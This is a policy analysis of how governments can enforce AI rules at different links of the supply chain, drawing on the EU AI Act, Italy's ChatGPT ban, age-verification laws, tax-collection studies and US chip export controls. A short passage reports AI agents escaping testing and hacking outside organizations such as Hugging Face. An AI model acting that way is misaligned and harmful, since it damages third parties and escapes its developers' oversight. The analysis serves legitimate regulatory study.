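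The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The table lists the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models, which Gao and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) both describe.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
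|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it |
| 93 | Order the developer to reduce a risk, or to take the model off the market |
| 101 | Fine the developer |

The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, Stan notes, so a foreign developer can't safely wait out an investigation by staying silent. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission adopted procedures on 20 July 2026 for evaluating models through their APIs, the interfaces that other companies' programs use. Evaluators in Brussels can therefore test a Californian model without visiting California, but they would see only its answers and would need other evidence to learn how the developer trained it.

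The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office expects developers to have prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. If a developer has no European office, the representative gives officials someone in the EU they can reach. Mätzler's firm represents foreign developers, so he has an interest in stressing the need for a representative, but the Act does require most developers from outside the EU to appoint one.

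Of Bradford's five conditions, the EU is weakest on the capacity to enforce. In July 2026 Brussels responded to a run of AI incidents with a new team of 38 people, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

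Member states, which enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems, are further behind. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission whom to contact. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

Foreign governments can also push back. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminate against American technology companies.

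### Who signed the code, and what reached Europe late

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code, and the Commission concentrates on checking that they follow it (European Commission, 2025). Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four are still on the Commission's official list of 21 companies in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as is Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

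Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 and complained that the rules stifled innovation, according to Kroet and Hess (2025). The AI Act binds Meta anyway, and Meta still serves Europeans. The leading Chinese developers, which publish the strongest open models, did not sign either. The signatures are only modest evidence that developers accept the Act's duties, since companies may have signed just to reduce their paperwork.

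Several companies have launched AI products in the EU later than elsewhere or have kept them out.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Talks with privacy regulators |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | No specific law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | License excluded people and companies based in the EU | Unpredictable regulation |
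| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | EU competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific law |

Four of the five reached the EU within about ten months. A five-month delay like Apple's would have cost the developer in the example above about $330 million of its $800 million yearly EU profit, far more than the $60 million for testing. Companies can evidently bear large costs while they wait for a legal question to be settled, though they also launch in stages for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips. All five launches took place before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and the laws that companies blamed dealt mainly with privacy and competition. The launches are therefore weak evidence about whether a developer would hold back a model to avoid a safety test.

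### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. OpenAI cut off access from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT to study how much programmers depended on it. They compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, with about 6,400 in Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Users without an affiliation showed no such drop, and neither did broader measures of work.

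The drop looks less important in the paper that replaced the earlier study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It found no significant overall effect of the ban on the quantity or quality of programmers' output. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. Only the second result, a measure of quality, clearly survived a correction for testing many outcomes at once. The study is also an imperfect test of losing access to AI, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout the ban.

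Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were getting around the block, using other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without it. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's index, which is scaled to a maximum of 100, and they averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, rose by about 9 percent that week, but only through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that searches for VPNs fell back to their earlier level once the ban ended. None of these figures measures how many people reached ChatGPT.

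Many Italians probably got around the ban on ChatGPT, but it changed OpenAI's conduct within a month because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back. OpenAI also had its business in the rest of the EU at stake, since the same privacy law applies there and European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT that April.

By contrast, when the Italian authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores that week. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, so the company had little Italian profit to protect.

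### Age checks on American websites

American laws on pornography websites provide better evidence about users, because many states adopted similar rules at different times. Louisiana began requiring such sites to verify visitors' ages in January 2023, and about two dozen states have followed. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google's index of search terms to measure how searches changed. They used states without a law to estimate how many searches the other states would have had without one.

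Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that obeyed them, were 51 percent lower than expected. Searches for XVideos, the largest site that ignored them, were 48 percent higher, and searches for VPNs were 24 percent higher. The researchers had published their method in advance, and 3,200 variants of the analysis gave consistent results. In a replication by the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, the rise in VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks.

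The conduct of Pornhub and XVideos fits the condition for staying in a market. Pornhub stayed in Louisiana, where a state system could confirm that visitors were adults without revealing who they were. In nearly all the other states, which demanded documents or face scans, it blocked everybody. XVideos, which belongs to a Czech company, carried on as before. American courts had found that both sites did business in the United States, but Lang and colleagues expected fines to be harder to collect from a company in the Czech Republic.

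Search figures can't show how many of Pornhub's visitors went elsewhere, since each percentage has a different starting point. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, had records of actual browsing from about 550,000 American internet users. They assigned each device to a state by its owner's home, so they could still see visits made through a VPN. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest sites before the restrictions:

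- About 50 hours continued on sites that never restricted access.
- About 30 continued on restricted sites, probably through VPNs.
- About 10 moved to sites that ignored the law.
- About 10 stopped.

Leakage was therefore about 90 percent. That figure overstates the laws' failure, because the study covered only adults, whom the laws did not aim to keep out. Indirect evidence on how minors responded was mixed. The study also could not track private browsing, and 87 percent of the devices were desktop computers, although most visits to these sites come from phones.

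AI developers have better ways to tell where their customers are. A person who pays for a chatbot gives a card number and often a billing address, and a company that buys access for 500 employees signs a contract. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices. Leakage through VPNs should therefore be much lower among paying customers than among free users.

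The 50 hours on sites that ignored the law are a greater concern, because users did not have to do anything to get around the law. An AI service with no office, assets or paying customers in a country could ignore that country's rules, as XVideos did. The government could then act only through intermediaries, by asking app stores to drop the app or internet providers to block the site.

### Dangers that don't come from local customers

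A rule about serving customers doesn't cover people who run downloaded weights on their own computers, because that use involves no sale or service.

Harms can also cross borders when the service does not. Suppose one in ten of the people who would use an AI model to attack hospitals lives in the EU, and an EU rule makes developers refuse to help with cyberattacks. If developers apply the refusals only to European accounts, nine in ten of those attackers can still get a model's help, and a hospital in Munich is hardly safer. The rule affects all of them only if developers apply the refusals worldwide. But refusals are among the easiest things to vary by country, so a developer whose customers elsewhere dislike them may well limit them to the EU. Duties to test a model or protect its weights are more likely to have effects beyond the EU, because customers in every country use the same model.

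A model can also do harm before it has any customers. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations, and the cases raise doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on unreleased OpenAI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of that attack from a company blog post, Gao reports.

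The EU still has some power over both companies because they sell other models to Europeans. A legislature could use it by making sales conditional on how a company behaves before release. The US Food and Drug Administration already does something similar with drug factories in India and China, which can't sell their drugs to Americans if they turn its inspectors away. The EU could require any developer that sells a model in Europe to report serious incidents involving its unreleased ones. A developer could escape that duty only by giving up all its European sales. The Commission would still depend on the developer to notice the incident.

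## Is it better to regulate one link or several?

Applying rules at several links could tell a regulator more, because a developer's cloud provider or power company might notice an incident before the developer does. The regulator would also have more companies to watch. Tax authorities have long faced a similar choice about where along a chain of businesses to collect, and economists have measured the effects of changing the collection point.

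### Moving the diesel tax up the chain

Diesel in the United States passes from about 1,300 fuel terminals to regional distributors and then to filling stations. Each state decides which of these businesses pays its diesel tax. *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2013) examines the 29 times that states changed the collection point between 1986 and 2006. All but one moved it up the chain.

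When a state stopped collecting diesel tax from filling stations, the amount of diesel taxed rose by 6.7 percent if distributors became responsible and by 8.2 percent if terminals did. Moving collection from distributors to terminals had no clear effect on the taxed amount. A 10-cent tax raised the pump price by about 9 cents where filling stations paid it and by about 11 cents where terminals did, probably because stations that evaded the tax had passed some of the savings on to drivers.

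States chose when to switch, so a general campaign against evasion, for example, could have caused part of the rise. But the taxed amount jumped in the year of the change, and the states that switched differed little from the rest. The published version, *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (2016), also found that revenue rose when states collected from wholesalers instead of retailers.

Fuel terminals are easy to watch because there are few of them, but their operators don't know how buyers will use the fuel. Truck diesel is chemically the same as heating oil, which is untaxed, so a dishonest distributor could buy "heating oil" and sell it to filling stations. In October 1993 the federal government began requiring terminals to put red dye in untaxed fuel, and reported sales of highway diesel rose by 25 to 30 percent that month. Fab operators can likewise count chips but can't see who will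 use them. Location signals from chips would work somewhat like the dye, because the signals would stay with the chips after they leave the fab.

### Firms whose records check each other

Governments collect a value-added tax at every stage of a supply chain. Suppose a mill sells cloth to a shop for $60, the shop sells it for $100, and the tax rate is 20 percent. The mill pays $12. The shop owes $20 minus the $12 on the mill's receipt, so it pays $8. If the shop hides the sale, the government still has the mill's $12, whereas a sales tax collected only from shops would have brought in nothing. The IGC, a London research center on economic growth, makes the same point about countries where many retailers evade tax.

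The shop wants a receipt for as much as possible, while the mill wants to report as little as possible. Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested whether such opposed interests keep firms honest. Chile's tax authority sent letters suggesting a higher risk of audit to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, while about 307,000 others got no letter. The letters raised the median firm's tax payment by 7.6 percent over the next four months. Among firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms, the increase came from sales to consumers, who have no use for a receipt. Reported sales to other firms barely changed, which suggests that firms had already been declaring most of them.

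In another experiment, the authority warned half of a group of 5,600 small firms, all suspected of evasion, that an audit was coming. The warned firms' suppliers became about 4 percentage points more likely to declare more tax than a year earlier. Their customers' payments didn't change. This is the pattern we would expect from opposed interests, because the warned firms' purchase records could expose their suppliers.

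Most Chilean firms kept these records in handwritten books that the authority saw only during an audit. Before the warning, the suspected firms had the same paper trail as everyone else. Records therefore seem to deter evasion only when firms expect someone to check them.

### Tax havens outside the treaties

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, told each tax haven to sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information or face sanctions. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Johannesen and Zucman's *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014) uses confidential data on deposits in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to mid-2011, broken down by the depositors' country. They could see, for example, how French deposits in Switzerland changed after the two countries signed a treaty, and compare them with deposits that no treaty covered.

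A treaty between a country and a tax haven reduced the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11 percent. The effect on tax evaders was probably larger, perhaps 22 percent, since they seem to own only about half of those deposits. But total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion, because much of the money moved to other havens. Each additional treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2 percent in havens that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that did. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the standard and its deposits grew by 60 percent, while Guernsey signed 19 and lost 15 percent.

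The treaties were also weak because a government could ask only about a named person it already had reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under all its treaties from 2006 to 2010, although one Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that one agreement covering all havens would work better than separate treaties. More than 100 governments have since agreed to exchange account information automatically.

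### Where activity went after each chip rule

US chip controls have also moved activity to places or links that the latest rule didn't cover.

| US measure | Link it tightened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: ban on selling the most advanced chips to China | Chips | Nvidia designed weaker chips for China; Chinese companies rented advanced ones |
| March 2023: Inspur added to the Entity List | Companies | Its American server business continued under a new name |
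| November 2023: licenses for Chinese-owned buyers in any country | Chips | Chinese companies rented from independent providers in Southeast Asia |
| December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory | Fabs | Huawei made a chip that uses slower memory |
| April 2025: licenses for Nvidia's H20 | Chips | Smuggling rose until the government eased the rule |
| November 2026: limits on remote access | Cloud contracts | Too early to tell; Chinese companies could still rent in the United States |

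The order of events doesn't prove that each rule caused the shift that followed it. Chinese demand for computing power was growing throughout, and some companies would have rented chips anyway. But a safety regulator should expect developers that want to escape a rule to look for the nearest unregulated link.

### What a second link adds

Suppose a regulator has $50 million a year. If it spends everything at one link, 10 percent of the activity escapes. If it splits the money between two links through which all the activity passes, 20 percent escapes at each. If the two checks are independent, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, escapes both. But if the same 20 percent gets past both checks with the same forged ownership papers, the regulator would have done better with one link.

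A second check is most useful when it uses information the first lacks. A chip distributor and a cloud provider may both pass on a customer's false claim about who owns it, but a power meter's reading doesn't depend on what the customer says.

### Matching records across links

A regulator could compare chip sales, site inventories, power use and cloud customers. Suppose a seller reports shipping 10,000 H100s to a data center in Johor. The site's inventory should list the same serial numbers. If the site uses about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, as Google's Omaha site does, its meter should show around 12 megawatts when the chips are busy. The chips can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the provider can't bill customers for and use more than that in total.

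If half of the servers were dummies, the seller's records could still match the inventory, because the seller and the buyer would both want them to. But the meter would show about 6 megawatts at most. A reading of 30 megawatts would suggest that the site had unregistered chips. If the meter showed the chips working all month but the provider accounted for only 4 million chip-hours, an unlisted customer might be using the rest.

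None of these gaps would prove a violation. Chips sit idle while owners wait for customers, and one meter may serve several tenants. A smuggler could also run heaters to use up the missing 6 megawatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $430,000 a month, far less than the profit on 5,000 smuggled chips. But the provider would then have to invent customers for 3.6 million chip-hours a month and find the money for their payments. Each additional record makes the deception harder to keep up and usually involves another person who might talk.

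Tax records could be useful for the same reason as in Chile. A developer that hid a training run from a safety regulator would still want to deduct the cloud bill from its taxable profit. Many countries restrict the use of tax records for non-tax purposes, so lawmakers there would have to allow this use.

The records for the Johor site would be in three countries, since the seller reports to Washington, the power company is Malaysian and the cloud provider may be in Singapore. The governments could start by sharing only totals for each site, which would reveal little about individual customers, and exchange details if the totals disagreed. Once a model's weights are published, there is no comparable trail of records, because people who download them, like shoppers in Chile, don't need a receipt.

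### The H200 rule

The more a government can do at a link, the more tempted it may be to use that power for other purposes. The US justifies its controls on chips for China on national security grounds, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25 percent charge. The announcement followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

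BIS set the terms in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Until then it had presumed against granting licenses for such chips. Now it would judge each application separately if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sellers had to certify that:

- shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half of the number of the same chips that they had shipped to customers in the United States;
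- the sales would not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them;
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from each shipment in the United States.

The chips come from Taiwan, so the testing requirement sent them through the United States on their way to China. The government could then collect its 25 percent as a tariff on imports, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

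The volume cap was generous. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the cap could allow between 787,000 and 1 million H200s, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself in 2026. At the reported price of $27,000 each, the government's share would be $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly 30 times the 2025 BIS budget. A successful ban raises no money, so a government that earns billions from a trade has a reason to keep it going even if the danger grows.

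The condition about American customers would have been hard to meet honestly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that new H200s would use memory and factory capacity that American buyers needed. Making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of the newer B200s, which together have 1.7 times the computing power of those H200s. BIS had no published method for deciding whether this was happening.

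Supporters also argued that the sales helped American security, because Chinese companies that depend on American chips have less reason to develop their own. Huang said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". But the Chinese government also controlled access. Deliveries were still minimal in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). By August, China was approving imports case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each buyer was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Chinese chips had meanwhile taken much of the market.

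Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the cap. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

The H200 rule took effect the day it was published, without a public comment period, because US export control law exempts such changes. The H20 had gone through a similar reversal in 2025, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. If chip supply depended on safety testing under the same law, a president could drop that condition just as quickly in exchange for a trade deal. Congress could make this harder by writing the condition into a statute.

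### Using a chokepoint for information or for exclusion

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe the wider pattern in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Some governments make little use of the important hubs on their territory because they lack the laws or agencies they would need to do so.

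Their main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messages tell banks to make international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure, and it suspended some again in 2018, while European governments were trying to preserve trade with Iran.

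Using a link to gather information can conflict with using it to cut people off. People who know that a government may cut them off have a reason to build another network, and if they do, the government loses the information it used to get from them. A safety regulator that mainly wants to know who is training large models would do better to keep its reporting rules separate from trade sanctions. A Chinese company might register a cluster with a safety agency if registration had no other consequences, but it would be foolish to do so if the list went straight to officials deciding whom to cut off.

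### Replacement and expense

Replacing a chokepoint can be very hard. Britain, France and Germany set up their own channel for trade with Iran in 2019, and it handled only one transaction before they closed it in 2023. China has done much better at replacing American chips, though heavy use of export controls explains only part of its effort, since China already wanted its own chip industry.

Suppose a link covers 90 percent of the risky activity, and using it only for safety would reduce that coverage by 2 percentage points a year as other countries developed substitutes. If a government also used the link in trade disputes, and this raised the loss to 8 points a year, coverage after eight years would be 26 percent instead of 74 percent. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows why a safety regulator should care what else a government does with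 the same link.

Policing several links also costs more. A safety agency would have to hire inspectors who understand chips, data centers and models. Honest companies would also spend more, since they would have to send similar information to several offices. If a seller, a bank and a cloud provider all have to check the same customer, each may assume the others have done it properly.

The diesel results suggest that regulators should stop adding links when another would add nothing. Moving collection away from thousands of filling stations brought in more tax, but moving it one step further did not. Using existing records, such as electricity bills and customs declarations, would cost much less than starting inspections at another link.

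### How few governments would have to agree?

About 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, according to the Institute for Progress, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China has about 9 percent. These figures come from different sources, but together they suggest that these two governments have authority over the sites that hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power.

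| Links | Fewest governments | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and developers in the United States | 1 | About a quarter of computing power, and developers abroad |
| The same links in the United States and China | 2 | About a sixth of computing power |
| Chip sales, data centers and cloud contracts in Southeast Asia | 3 or more: the United States and each host country | Sites that use only Chinese chips |
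| Chipmaking machines, fabs and memory | 5: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Chinese fabs |
| Published weights | Nearly all | Copies in any country that stays out |

The counts assume that governments enforce what they agree to. The United States could impose some of these rules alone, but it would need host governments to let inspectors in. An agreement among five governments would take longer to reach, but it would be harder for any one of them to trade away, as Washington did with its controls on the H200.

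Among agreements between a few countries, one between the United States and China would be the most valuable, because each is the most likely place to go to escape the other's rules. It is also the hardest to imagine while the United States is trying to deny China computing power. Neither would readily let the other's inspectors into its data centers, though each can already watch the largest sites by satellite.

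Countries that stayed out could attract developers seeking to escape the rules, as Cyprus attracted deposits. But this would be harder for them than it was for Cyprus, because a bank can accept more deposits almost at once, while hosting large training runs requires chips. The governments that control the chip supply could deny chips to a country that advertised a lack of rules, and Malaysia's quick response to the US blacklisting of Megaspeed suggests that some hosts would yield to such pressure.

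An agreement can also look broader than it is. Almost a third of the treaties that tax havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which helped them reach the G20's target of 12 treaties but did not help the countries losing tax. Governments that agree on AI rules could avoid this by setting a target for the share of computing power covered instead of the number of signatures.
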